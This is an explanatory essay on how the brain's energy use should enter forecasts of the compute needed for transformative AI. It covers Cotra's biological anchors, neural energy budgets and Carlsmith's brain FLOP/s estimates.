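# How the Brain's Energy Efficiency Should Inform Forecasts of the Compute Needed for Transformative AI

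## Where the brain's energy use enters a forecast of AI

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. The computing hardware at the largest AI data center in operation, the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, can draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. That is about fifty million times the brain's consumption, and more than the city of San Diego uses on average.

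Forecasters of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, have long used the brain as a guide because it is the only known system that can do the work they have in mind. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and forecasters disagree about what this implies. Some infer that AI is far from matching the brain because machines use so much more energy. Others take the brain as proof that intelligence needs little energy, and conclude that transformative AI could arrive soon. Still others think the brain's energy use is irrelevant. Judging between these views requires knowing which number in a forecast the 20 watts should change.

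### Units, and one identity

A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of energy use equal to one joule per second. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 1.7 million joules a day, or roughly half a kilowatt-hour. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a billion watts.

The corresponding unit for an amount of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, defines it as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a computer. FLOP/s, the number of FLOP done each second, measures speed. Estimates in this field differ so widely that forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

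AI companies use FLOP both to train models and to run them. Training adjusts a model's internal settings, called parameters, over an enormous body of examples until its outputs are good. The finished model then runs each time somebody sends it a request. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent frontier training at around 10²⁶ FLOP and a chatbot's reply at around 10¹⁴, so one training run takes as much computation as a trillion replies. The brain learns and acts at the same time on the same 20 watts, so a forecaster who uses that figure has to decide whether it represents what it takes to run a mind or part of what it takes to make one.

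One identity connects the two kinds of unit:

energy = FLOP ÷ FLOP per joule

The energy a computation uses equals its total FLOP divided by the hardware's FLOP per joule, so power equals FLOP/s divided by FLOP per joule. At an illustrative 5×10¹¹ FLOP per joule, a data center would use 2×10¹⁴ joules, or about 56 gigawatt-hours, for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the run lasted 100 days, the average power draw would be 23 megawatts.

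Engineers can measure every term for a chip, but only the energy for a brain. They have to infer the brain's FLOP/s from how much computation would be enough to match what it does. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough. At 20 watts, that is 5×10¹³ FLOP per joule, a hundred times the data center's figure above. This ratio is the efficiency gap, and it is as uncertain as the FLOP/s estimate. Carlsmith also finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, which would put the gap anywhere from a factor of one (no gap) to a factor of ten thousand.

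### The biological anchors model

Older forecasts, notably those of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, asked when a computer as powerful as the brain would become available. Carlsmith notes that having the hardware to run an AI system is not enough, because someone also has to train the system, which means running it a great many times. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), presented the first thorough public model of the compute needed for training. Most later arguments about brains and AI dates are either based on this model or directed against it.

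Cotra narrows the question to a single trained model, many copies of which would together have a transformative effect, and estimates when somebody will be able to afford to train it. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra quantified that effect as the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

On one side stands the compute required. This is a probability distribution over the FLOP it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020, and it shifts downward in later years as algorithms improve. On the other side stands the compute affordable, which is the money a developer will spend on one run multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys. In symbols, the probability that the run is affordable in year Y is the probability that

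R ÷ A(Y) ≤ D(Y) × C(Y)

where R is the requirement with 2020 algorithms, A the gain from better algorithms since then, D the dollars and C the FLOP per dollar. Multiplying through by A turns the right-hand side into effective compute, meaning physical compute times the algorithmic gain. Either arrangement is fine as long as A appears only once.

According to Epoch AI's visual summary of the model, Cotra assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of compute halves about every two and a half years until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude. Cotra also assumed that spending doubles every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP. In the lay summary *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky estimates that in 2021 a run for a model ten times the size of a brain, on tasks that take days or months, would have cost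 about a million trillion dollars. With Cotra's trends, the probability that someone can afford the run reaches 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050, and 78% by 2100.

Biology enters the forecast through R. A biological anchor is a quantity from nature used as a starting guess for the compute that transformative AI needs. Cotra uses six anchors and weights each by her probability that it best describes the run that would work with the least compute.

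| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs between birth and age 32, after a large upward correction | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A model somewhat larger than the brain learns as 2020 networks did, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The model runs on as many FLOP/s, but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3×10³³ | 10% |
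| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback after hours or days | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | The requirement is larger than the evolution anchor predicts | none given | 10% |

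The neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight, and the brain's FLOP/s does more work in them than the table shows. Cotra starts from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and raises it tenfold, to 10¹⁶, because human designs may do worse than biological ones. This factor is the engineering adjustment. The training requirement is then

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, the time in which it takes in as much as a person would in one second. H is the horizon, the number of subjective seconds before the model gets useful feedback on what it did. P is the number of parameters, with a median of about 3×10¹⁴, and K × P^α is the number of rounds of feedback a model of that size needs. Cotra puts α at about 0.8. A model with a larger F normally has a larger P too, so an error in brain FLOP/s enters this formula twice, but it enters the lifetime anchor only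 once. If the true figure is ten times higher, this formula's requirement rises by a factor of 10 for F and another 10^0.8 for P, or about sixtyfold in total.

Cotra told Filan that brain FLOP/s was the most important parameter to get right, and that the model's estimates of training compute span about 22 orders of magnitude. So far, though, the forecast's big error has been in algorithmic progress (A), which no measurement of the brain would have corrected. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the model's structure and its forecast of spending have held up well, but a median in the 2050s no longer looks plausible. Algorithms improved about threefold a year, whereas Cotra had expected around 30%, and effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. When John Crox put the measured rates into a descendant of the model, it gave 2030.

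### Four uses of energy

Energy can enter this model in four places, and the joules do a different job in each.

The brain's energy use can put a physical cap on estimates of its FLOP/s. Erasing one bit of information must dissipate a minimum amount of heat, called the Landauer limit, which restricts how many bits a device running on the brain's 20 watts can erase per second. Carlsmith calculates that an idealized computer with this energy budget could perform at most about 7×10²¹ standard FLOP/s. A forecaster who accepts this as a bound on the brain can rule out any higher estimate of the FLOP/s needed to match it. The cap is almost seven orders of magnitude above Carlsmith's best guess, though, so it removes only the highest estimates. Carlsmith also doesn't consider the cap conclusive, since the brain need not work by anything that resembles a FLOP.

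Energy use can also serve as evidence of how far human engineering lags behind biology. The forecaster compares artifacts with their biological counterparts, such as cameras with eyes, finds that the artifacts tend to use one to three orders of magnitude more energy, and supposes that AI designs will need more FLOP than the brain by some similar factor. Cotra's tenfold engineering adjustment rests partly on this reasoning. It extends inefficiency in energy to inefficiency in FLOP by analogy, without converting joules into FLOP, so a person could accept all the measurements and still reject the conclusion.

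Forecasts can also use the energy that went into learning. Rearranging the identity gives FLOP = energy × FLOP per joule, which converts the total energy used in a childhood, or in the evolution of nervous systems, into training compute. *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* applies this to evolution and arrives at upper bounds of 2×10⁴⁰ and 6×10⁴⁰ FLOP, a little under Cotra's median. Cotra's lifetime anchor instead counts FLOP directly, at 10¹⁵ a second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra then multiplies this figure by about a thousand, partly because of an energy analogy. The analogy likens the computation of a lifetime to the energy used to manufacture an artifact, and human products do worse on manufacturing energy than on operating energy, by three to five orders of magnitude.

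The remaining use of energy in forecasts is to estimate whether a shortage of electricity for data centers, or of money to pay for it, could limit the size of a training run. This doesn't involve the brain. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* applies the identity to growth rates. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, but part of that growth needs no extra power, because leading AI chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year and training runs are getting longer. Power demand therefore grows by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year, which would bring the largest single run to between 4 and 16 gigawatts by 2030. The largest power plant in the United States can generate about 7 gigawatts, although, as Ostrovsky points out, developers could link several sites. Money is the weaker constraint, since energy costs little compared with the chips that use it.

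The physical cap, the comparison with artifacts and the energy used for learning all bear on how much compute transformative AI requires. The supply of power and money bears on how much compute developers can buy and power. The most common error with brain energy data is using a number relevant to one of these quantities to estimate the other.

A model that runs on Cotra's 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in the data center imagined earlier, at 5×10¹¹ FLOP per joule, draws 20 kilowatts, a thousand times what a brain does. The model needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s however much electricity each FLOP takes, so the chips' inefficiency is no reason to raise the compute requirement. It does raise the power bill, which at ten cents a kilowatt-hour comes to two dollars an hour, but the forecast already includes that bill in the price of compute when it estimates how much compute is affordable. A forecaster who also multiplies F by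 a thousand counts the inefficiency twice. Because the number of parameters depends on F too, this mistake raises the training requirement by a factor of about 250,000.

The reverse mistake is to conclude that transformative AI needs less compute because chips became 40% more efficient in a year. Each FLOP now takes less energy, but the number of FLOPs needed is the same. Forecasters can catch both mistakes by asking whether a number would change if a better chip went on sale tomorrow. If it would, it belongs in the estimate of how much compute developers can afford.

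The ratio of fifty million between the power used by New Carlisle and by a brain can be factored in the same way. The site could run about 50,000 copies of the imagined model at once, at 20 kilowatts each, so the number of copies accounts for most of the ratio. The remaining factor of a thousand is the extra power each copy uses compared with a brain. The efficiency gap accounts for a factor of 100 of this, and Cotra's engineering adjustment accounts for the other factor of ten. Of these factors, only the engineering adjustment changes the compute required.

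## Measuring how much energy the brain spends on computing

The 20 watts in these comparisons is the power used by a whole adult brain. It includes work such as cell repair, so a forecaster who wants to know how much power the brain uses for computing has to decide how much of the total to count. Physiologists can measure the total fairly well, but they mostly have to rely on models to estimate how much goes to each of the brain's activities. Depending on what one counts as computing, the answer can range from about 0.1 watts to the full 20.

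### Where the 20 watts comes from

The brain runs almost entirely on glucose and stores very little of it, so the amount it takes from the blood is close to the amount it uses. Physiologists calculate that amount by multiplying the rate of blood flow by the difference in glucose concentration between the blood entering the brain and the blood leaving it. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) cites a median of 77 milligrams a minute for young adults. Burning a mole of glucose (180 grams) releases about 2.8 million joules, so 77 milligrams a minute comes to 20 watts. This assumes that the brain burns all of its glucose completely. Physiologists can check that assumption by measuring oxygen uptake in the same way, because burning one molecule of glucose takes six molecules of oxygen.

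Researchers measure energy use in individual brain regions with positron emission tomography (PET). PET uses a radioactive relative of glucose that cells absorb but cannot fully break down (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025, *The metabolic costs of cognition*). This tracer builds up fastest where cells use the most glucose, and the scanner records where it accumulates.

Published totals vary a little. Jamadar and colleagues give 17 watts, and *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* uses 12, both within a factor of two of 20 watts. This disagreement is small compared with the range Carlsmith finds plausible for brain FLOP/s, which spans four orders of magnitude.

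Cells use glucose to make adenosine triphosphate (ATP), a small molecule that powers most of their machinery. Lennie assumes that one molecule of glucose yields 30 of ATP, so each ATP takes about 1.6×10⁻¹⁹ joules of glucose to make. Much of that energy is lost as heat. *Estimating the energy requirements for long term memory formation* (Girard, Jiang and van Rossum, 2023) uses a conversion efficiency of 43%, at which a brain that burns 20 watts of glucose gets only about 8.6 watts from ATP. Neuroscientists count ATP, but the 20-watt figure is for glucose, so confusing the two causes an error of more than a factor of two. The conversions to joules below use the glucose figure unless they mention ATP.

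### From ions to joules

A bottom-up energy budget starts with the individual neuron. A neuron at rest keeps sodium ions mostly outside its membrane and potassium ions mostly inside, and its inside is about 70 millivolts more negative than its outside. To send a signal, called a spike or action potential, the neuron opens channels that let sodium in, which briefly reverses the voltage, and then lets potassium out, which restores it. A protein in the membrane pumps the sodium back out, using one ATP molecule for every three sodium ions. Most of the energy that neurons use for signaling goes into this pumping, so a modeler can estimate the energy a spike uses by counting the sodium ions that have to be pumped out.

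*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) estimates how much energy signaling uses in rodents. Gray matter is the tissue that holds the neurons' cell bodies and most of their connections. In rodent cortex, the brain's outer layer, a neuron's axon (its output fiber) runs for about 4 centimeters through the gray matter and is 0.3 micrometers thick. From the area of the axon's membrane and the charge it holds per unit of area, Attwell and Laughlin calculated that a spike needs at least 2.4×10⁸ sodium ions to change the axon's voltage by 100 millivolts. Including the cell body and the dendrites, the branches that receive signals, raises the minimum to 2.9×10⁸ ions.

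Attwell and Laughlin then multiplied the number of sodium ions by four, giving 11.5×10⁸, because sodium and potassium flow partly at the same time and cancel each other out, so more sodium has to enter to produce the same change in voltage. Pumping these ions out, at three ions per ATP, takes 3.8×10⁸ ATP.

The spike then reaches about 8,000 synapses, the junctions between neurons. Attwell and Laughlin assume that a quarter of them release a packet of glutamate, a chemical messenger. The glutamate opens channels in the receiving neuron, which lets in more sodium for that neuron to pump out. Each packet requires about 1.6×10⁵ ATP, or 2.5×10⁻¹⁴ joules, mostly for the receiving neuron's pumping. The 2,000 packets use 3.3×10⁸ ATP, nearly as much as the spike itself. In total, a spike and its effects use 7.1×10⁸ ATP, or about 1.1×10⁻¹⁰ joules.

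Neurons also leak ions when they are not firing. Attwell and Laughlin estimate that maintaining the resting voltage of a neuron and its supporting cells, called glia, uses 4.4×10⁸ ATP per second. At an average of four spikes per second, which they took from the upper end of recordings in awake rats, the total is 3.3×10⁹ ATP per neuron per second. Multiplying by the number of neurons in a gram of cortex gives 30 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute.

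Measured glucose uptake in rat gray matter corresponds to between 33 and 50 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. Experiments in which researchers blocked the sodium pump or induced a coma suggest that about 10 of those micromoles go to housekeeping, the upkeep that cells need whether or not they send signals. Adding this 10 to the modeled 30 gives 40, which is within the measured range.

### Why the budget changed

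The factor of four turned out to be far too high for these neurons. It came from work on the squid giant axon, an unusually thick nerve fiber that physiologists favored because it is easy to study. In The Scientist's *Neurons don't waste energy*, the neuroscientist Michael Häusser compared the overlap between the two currents to "hitting the gas and the brake at the same time."

Alle, Roth and Geiger (2009), in *Energy-efficient action potentials in hippocampal mossy fibers*, measured the currents in thin axons from the rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory. The sodium current died away quickly and the potassium current started late, so they hardly overlapped, and sodium entry was only 1.3 times the theoretical minimum. In the same year, Carter and Bean found a factor of 1.24 in pyramidal neurons, the main type in the cortex.

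In *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) replaced four with 1.24 in the cortical model and changed nothing else. This reduced the estimated energy used for action potentials by 69% and the total for signaling by about a third.

| Share of signaling energy in rodent cortex | Attwell and Laughlin | Howarth and colleagues |
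| --- | --- | --- |
| Receptors in the receiving neuron | 34% | 50% |
| Action potentials | 47% | 21% |
| Resting voltage | 13% | 20% |
| Triggering the release of glutamate | 3% | 5% |
| Recycling glutamate | 3% | 4% |
| Total, micromoles of ATP per gram per minute | 30 | 20.4 |

The original budget matched the measured total even though its largest entry was about three times too high, so a matching total is weak evidence that the shares are right. The corrected budget fits less well. With housekeeping at a quarter of all energy use, the total is 27 micromoles, which is below the measured range. Howarth and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that housekeeping uses more than a quarter. Raising its share to half brings the total to 41 micromoles.

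Further corrections are likely. A recent review, *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, accepts that the older budgets overestimated the energy used by spikes, but suggests they may have underestimated the energy used to recycle the packets that hold glutamate.

The shares also don't carry over from one part of the brain to another. In the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement, Howarth and colleagues estimate that maintaining the resting voltage uses 54% of signaling energy, because the region has so many tiny neurons with long axons. The shares don't carry over neatly from rats to people either. Human cortex has fewer neurons per gram than rat cortex but about as many synapses, so each neuron has more of them. Attwell and Laughlin calculated that with ten times as many synapses per neuron, the receptors' share in their budget would rise from 34% to about 74%.

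### How often human neurons can fire

Lennie instead started from the measured energy use of human cortex and calculated how many spikes it could support. Scaling up the 2001 model for longer axons and dendrites, and for 17,500 synapses per neuron, gave 2.4×10⁹ ATP molecules per spike, or about 3.7×10⁻¹⁰ joules. This is 3.3 times the energy per spike in a rat.

Scans show that the human cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute, which yields 3.4×10²¹ molecules of ATP a minute across the whole cortex. Lennie assigned half of this ATP to the sodium pump, based on experiments with drugs that disable it. Maintaining the resting voltage of neurons and glia uses most of the pump's share. The remaining 3.9×10²⁰ molecules a minute is available for spikes, enough for each of the cortex's 19 billion neurons to fire 0.16 times a second, or about once every six seconds.

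This rate was inferred through several subtractions rather than observed directly, so it is sensitive to errors in each of them. When Lennie changed a set of assumptions at once, always in the direction that allowed more spikes, the rate rose to 0.94 a second. The model also includes the squid factor, but correcting it from four to 1.24 raises the rate only to about 0.22, because the receiving neurons account for most of the energy a human spike uses. The conclusion that the rate is well below the four spikes a second assumed for rats seems fairly safe. This matters for estimates of brain FLOP/s, since some multiply the number of synapses by how often they are active.

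A cruder check requires no assumption about spikes. Karbowski (2012), in *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains*, divided the measured energy use of primate cortex by the density of its synapses and got between 1.6×10⁵ and 2.8×10⁵ ATP per synapse per second. In the rodent budget, that is enough for one or two packets of glutamate, so an average synapse could transmit only once or twice a second even if cortex used all of its energy for transmission and none for housekeeping or the resting voltage. Lennie's figures imply a rate of about once every twelve seconds.

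### From signaling to computing

The share of the brain's energy that goes to signaling is less settled than the budgets might suggest. *The restless brain* gives 60 to 80%, and *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* cites evidence from rats and humans for about 80%. In *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016) say that only about half of the brain's energy directly serves information processing.

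Some of this disagreement is about what counts as signaling. Attwell and Laughlin include the energy spent maintaining a neuron's resting voltage, since the neuron couldn't fire without it, while Jamadar and colleagues don't. Jamadar and colleagues put signaling at 70% of energy use in gray matter, which would rise to 90% if they included the resting voltage. The share also depends on the type of tissue. In white matter, which consists mainly of long-distance axons, Jamadar and colleagues put signaling at only 18%.

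Engl and colleagues relied more on measurement and less on modeling than most researchers in this area. They took brain slices from young rats, blocked one housekeeping process at a time, and recorded how much the slices' oxygen consumption changed. Rebuilding the cell's internal scaffolding used the most energy, with actin accounting for 25% of oxygen consumption and microtubules for 22%. Making lipids accounted for 18%. These percentages come from slices of immature brain, and an intact adult brain may divide its energy differently.

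Signaling also includes the energy used to move information, which many people wouldn't call computing. Levy and Calvert separated the two in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (2021). They define computation as what happens inside a neuron as it combines its inputs before its next spike, and communication as passing on the result through action potentials and the release of chemical messengers. In their model, the human cortex uses 0.1 watts of ATP for computation and 3.5 watts for communication.

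The ratio of 35 between the energy used for communication and for computation has become a standard figure, and Jamadar and colleagues repeat it, but it depends heavily on the model. Sorting the entries in Howarth and colleagues' budget in roughly the same way gives a ratio of about 0.6. Communication, which includes action potentials and the release and recycling of glutamate, uses 30% of signaling energy. Computation, counted as the receptors through which the receiving neuron takes in its inputs, uses 50%.

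One reason for the difference is that the rodent budgets leave out the axons that run through white matter, whereas Levy and Calvert were interested in long-distance communication. Another possible reason is the current at each synapse. Attwell and Laughlin found that published values of this current in cortex varied more than tenfold, and any change in the value used directly changes the estimated energy spent on computation. The 0.1 watts is best treated as a low estimate from one model, under one definition of computing.

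### The extra cost of thinking hard

One way to try to avoid these definitions is to measure how much more energy the brain uses when somebody concentrates. Jamadar and colleagues put the increase at only about 5%, or roughly one watt. Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues had noticed decades earlier that mental effort barely changes the brain's total energy consumption.

This figure comes from indirect measurement. *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) explains that measuring ATP inside a living human brain would be highly invasive, so researchers rely on glucose uptake and blood flow. The figure is also an average, and energy use in individual regions can change a lot. Lennie cites scans in which visual cortex used about 50% more glucose when people went from darkness or closed eyes to watching a rich flickering display. Regions not involved in a task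 may use less energy during it, which helps keep the total steady.

Thinking takes more than one watt. The 5% is only the extra energy an already active brain uses to work on a problem, and it couldn't do that work without the other 95%. Even at rest, the brain consolidates memories and keeps up a level of background activity that, according to Jamadar and colleagues, lets it respond to a new task quickly and with little additional energy.

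### The cost of forming memories

The brain also uses energy to learn, which is the part of its work that most resembles training an AI model. The best-known evidence comes from fruit flies. Mery and Kawecki found that flies that had learned to associate an odor with a shock died about 20% sooner than other flies when later starved. Li and van Rossum, in *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity*, describe another experiment in which starving flies forced to form such memories lost 30% of their lifespan.

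Girard and colleagues turned the first result into joules. A fly uses energy at about 7 microwatts, and the flies that had learned died about 4.5 hours early, so the memory took around 110 millijoules. They made a second estimate from the extra sugar flies ate after learning, which came to 42 millijoules. Both numbers are very uncertain, with standard deviations of 100 and 160 millijoules. Taking 100 millijoules as a round figure and guessing that the memory holds about 10 bits, they arrived at 10 millijoules per bit. A solid-state drive needs about half a nanojoule to store a bit, about twenty million times less.

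The known chemistry of synapses can't explain such high energy use. Karbowski (2019), in *Metabolic constraints on synaptic learning and memory*, modeled the molecular reactions that strengthen or weaken synapses in rats and found that they typically use only 4 to 11% as much energy as fast excitatory transmission does. Girard and colleagues applied Karbowski's figures to the fly and got about 9 picojoules for an hour of changes at one synapse. A thousand such synapses would use 9 nanojoules. That is about seven orders of magnitude less than 100 millijoules, though they describe the gap as three. The missing energy may go to replaying the experience in the brain, or to changes in the fly's behavior or physiology that have little to do with storing information.

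If storing a bit took a human brain 10 millijoules, as it does a fly's, a brain that devoted its entire 20 watts to memory could store only about 170 million bits a day, or 21 megabytes. That might be a real limit, or the fly's figure might not apply to people. Until we know what the fly uses the energy for, its figure is a poor basis for estimating how much energy human learning takes.

### Choosing what to count

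All of these results give a forecaster several possible answers to the question of how much power the brain uses to compute.

| What the figure covers | Watts | How researchers arrive at it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole brain | 20 | Measured glucose uptake |
| Cortex | 8.8 | Measured glucose uptake per gram, multiplied by the estimated mass of the cortex |
| Cortex, without housekeeping | 4.4 to 6.6 | The figure above, less an estimated 25 to 50% |
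| Pumping out the ions that spikes let in, cortex only | 1.1 | Modeled by Lennie, at 13% of cortical energy |
| Extra power for a demanding task | 1 | Measured change in glucose uptake |
| Computation in cortex, as Levy and Calvert define it | 0.1 | Modeled, and counted in ATP |

The figure in the first row is 200 times the figure in the last. Part of that difference is an artifact, because the first row counts energy from glucose and the last counts energy from ATP. At an efficiency of 43%, supplying 0.1 watts of ATP takes about 0.23 watts of glucose, so the difference is a factor of about 90 when both are measured in glucose. For a fixed estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, its estimated FLOP per joule varies by the same factor.

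The power and FLOP/s estimates have to cover the same tissue doing the same work. A FLOP/s estimate for the whole brain should be paired with 20 watts, and one for the cortex alone with about 9 watts. *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* attributes 20 watts to the cortex alone, more than twice what Lennie's figures support. This mistake makes the cortex look less efficient than it is.

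The same rule applies to the machine. A chip's rated power includes the energy it spends moving data between memory and processor. Comparing that with the 0.1 watts for cortical computation would count communication for the machine but not for the brain, and would make the efficiency gap look up to 200 times wider than if the whole brain's 20 watts were used. The 20-watt figure is better for a comparison with a complete computer, and it also depends least on a model of what neurons do.

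## Converting the brain's watts into operations per joule

Dividing the brain's FLOP/s by its 20 watts gives its FLOP per joule, which forecasters can compare with a chip's. Physiologists know the brain's power use to within a factor of two, but published estimates of its FLOP/s differ by many orders of magnitude. The result therefore depends much more on how researchers model neurons than on how much power the brain uses.

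### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, relies mainly on what he calls the mechanistic method. The idea is that events inside a brain cell matter to a task only if they change the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets the signals right can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. The core of the estimate is a product of three numbers:

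FLOP/s = synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × FLOP per spike

Carlsmith assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses every second. Many older estimates assumed rates of about 100 a second. Carlsmith thinks this is too high, mainly because energy budgets such as Lennie's leave too little energy for so many spikes. The FLOP/s estimate therefore already depends partly on the brain's energy use, even before anyone divides the estimate by 20 watts.

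At the low end, Carlsmith allows one FLOP per spike. A spike reaching a synapse raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount called the synaptic weight, and a computer can reproduce that with one addition. In real synapses, though, the effect of a spike builds up and fades over some milliseconds, and glutamate release is partly random. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgets 40 FLOP for the time course alone. At the high end, Carlsmith uses 100 FLOP to cover these complications and leave some room for others the simple model misses. The product runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

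A simulation also has to compute when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation might update every neuron a thousand times a second, whereas in this estimate a synapse requires computation only when a spike arrives. These differences roughly cancel, so Carlsmith also estimates 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for firing. Learning might double the total. When AI developers train neural networks, working out how to adjust the network takes about as much computation as running it, and several of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted expected something similar for the brain.

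### Scaling up from the retina

Carlsmith's second approach, the functional method, takes the FLOP/s a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain and multiplies it by the size of the whole brain relative to that part. *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (Merkle, 1989) gives a simple example using the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million output cells each compare the light at one spot with the light around it. Merkle allows 100 additions for each comparison and 100 comparisons a second, or 10¹⁰ additions a second for the whole retina. The brain has 100 to 10,000 times as many nerve cells as the retina, so it would perform 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations a second.

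The multiplication is the weak step because it is valid only if the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cell as the retina. Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight for that reason and because it is unclear how much computation it takes to reproduce everything the retina does. Estimates based on some recent neural network models of retinal cells are much higher. Similar estimates for the visual cortex make him slightly more confident that the mechanistic range isn't much too low.

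### Why 10¹⁵ might be enough

Carlsmith considers 10¹⁵ FLOP/s probably enough, given the right software. That figure is in the middle of the mechanistic range on a logarithmic scale, and close to the compute required to run a popular simplified neuron model for the whole brain. He found the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones. Fairly simple models have predicted the spikes of real neurons well in some experiments, and artificial neural networks do complicated things with units much simpler than any realistic neuron. He also had the impression that most computational neuroscientists with a view on the matter would consider the more detailed models excessive.

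It is also easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than that it is necessary. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. That many bricks will do, but a better design might need far fewer. His 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is likewise an estimate of what is enough. He doesn't offer it as the number of FLOP/s the brain is "equivalent" to, a phrase he thinks has no single clear meaning.

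The most striking evidence for a higher number comes from Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a single cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. The network needed seven layers and, by Carlsmith's calculation, about 2×10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Using a network like this for every neuron in the brain would take 2×10²¹ FLOP/s. However, the neuron was a detailed computer simulation, a smaller network might have predicted it as well, and the brain may not depend on such exact timing. Also, a system that takes a large network to predict can't necessarily do everything the network can. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict. He put the chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

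These probabilities are one person's careful judgment, and no experiment has yet properly tested them. The obvious test is to model a whole nervous system using a given amount of compute and see whether the model behaves like the animal. Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, they still had no simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations, and the obstacle did not seem to be a shortage of FLOP/s.

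### Doing the division

Dividing Carlsmith's full range by 20 watts gives 5×10¹¹ to 5×10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, and his central figure gives 5×10¹³. Using the lowest published total, 12 watts, would raise all of these by a factor of 1.7, which hardly matters when the top of the range is ten thousand times the bottom.

Numerical precision matters somewhat more. A standard FLOP works on 32-bit numbers, but measurements suggest that a synapse's strength carries only a few bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough. Chips do more operations per joule at lower precision, so a forecaster who uses his figures should compare them with a chip's 8-bit rate.

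### Starting from the energy instead

Merkle also tried dividing the brain's power by the energy that one of its basic operations takes, which might seem to avoid this guesswork. He rounded the brain's power down from 25 watts to 10, reasoning that a good part of it doesn't go to useful computation. His basic operation was the movement of a nerve impulse along one millimeter of insulated axon, from one gap in the insulation (a node of Ranvier) to the next.

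A one-millimeter stretch of axon stores charge like a capacitor. Its capacitance C is about 9×10⁻¹³ farads, and the impulse discharges it through a voltage V of about 0.11 volts. The stored energy is ½CV², or about 5×10⁻¹⁵ joules. Dividing 10 watts by this energy gives 2×10¹⁵ one-millimeter jumps a second.

To convert jumps into synapse operations, Merkle estimated how far apart synapses are. People can recognize an image in about a tenth of a second. In that time, a signal can cross at most 100 synapses and probably travels about 100 millimeters, so he counted one synapse per millimeter.

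Both the energy and the spacing have problems. The 5×10⁻¹⁵ joules is electrical energy, and a cell would have to use about six times that much energy from glucose to pump the same charge back out. The spacing ignores axon branching. In Attwell and Laughlin's rodent cortex, an axon 4 centimeters long reaches 8,000 synapses, or 200 per millimeter. But those axons have no insulation, so they also use far more energy per millimeter. With the corrected sodium figure, a spike there uses about 2×10⁻¹⁵ joules for every synapse it reaches. This is within a factor of three of Merkle's number, but the agreement seems to be mostly luck.

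In *More than Moore with Neuromorphic Computing Architectures* (2017), the physicist Karlheinz Meier works in the other direction, from the number of operations to the energy each one uses. He splits the brain's 20 watts equally between spikes and synapses. If 10¹¹ neurons each fire once a second, 10 watts provides 10⁻¹⁰ joules per spike. If 10¹⁵ synapses each transmit once a second, the other 10 watts provides 10⁻¹⁴ joules per transmission. He checks these results against Attwell and Laughlin's work, using rounded figures of 10⁹ ATP per spike, 10⁵ ATP per transmission and 10⁻¹⁹ joules per ATP, and gets the same answers.

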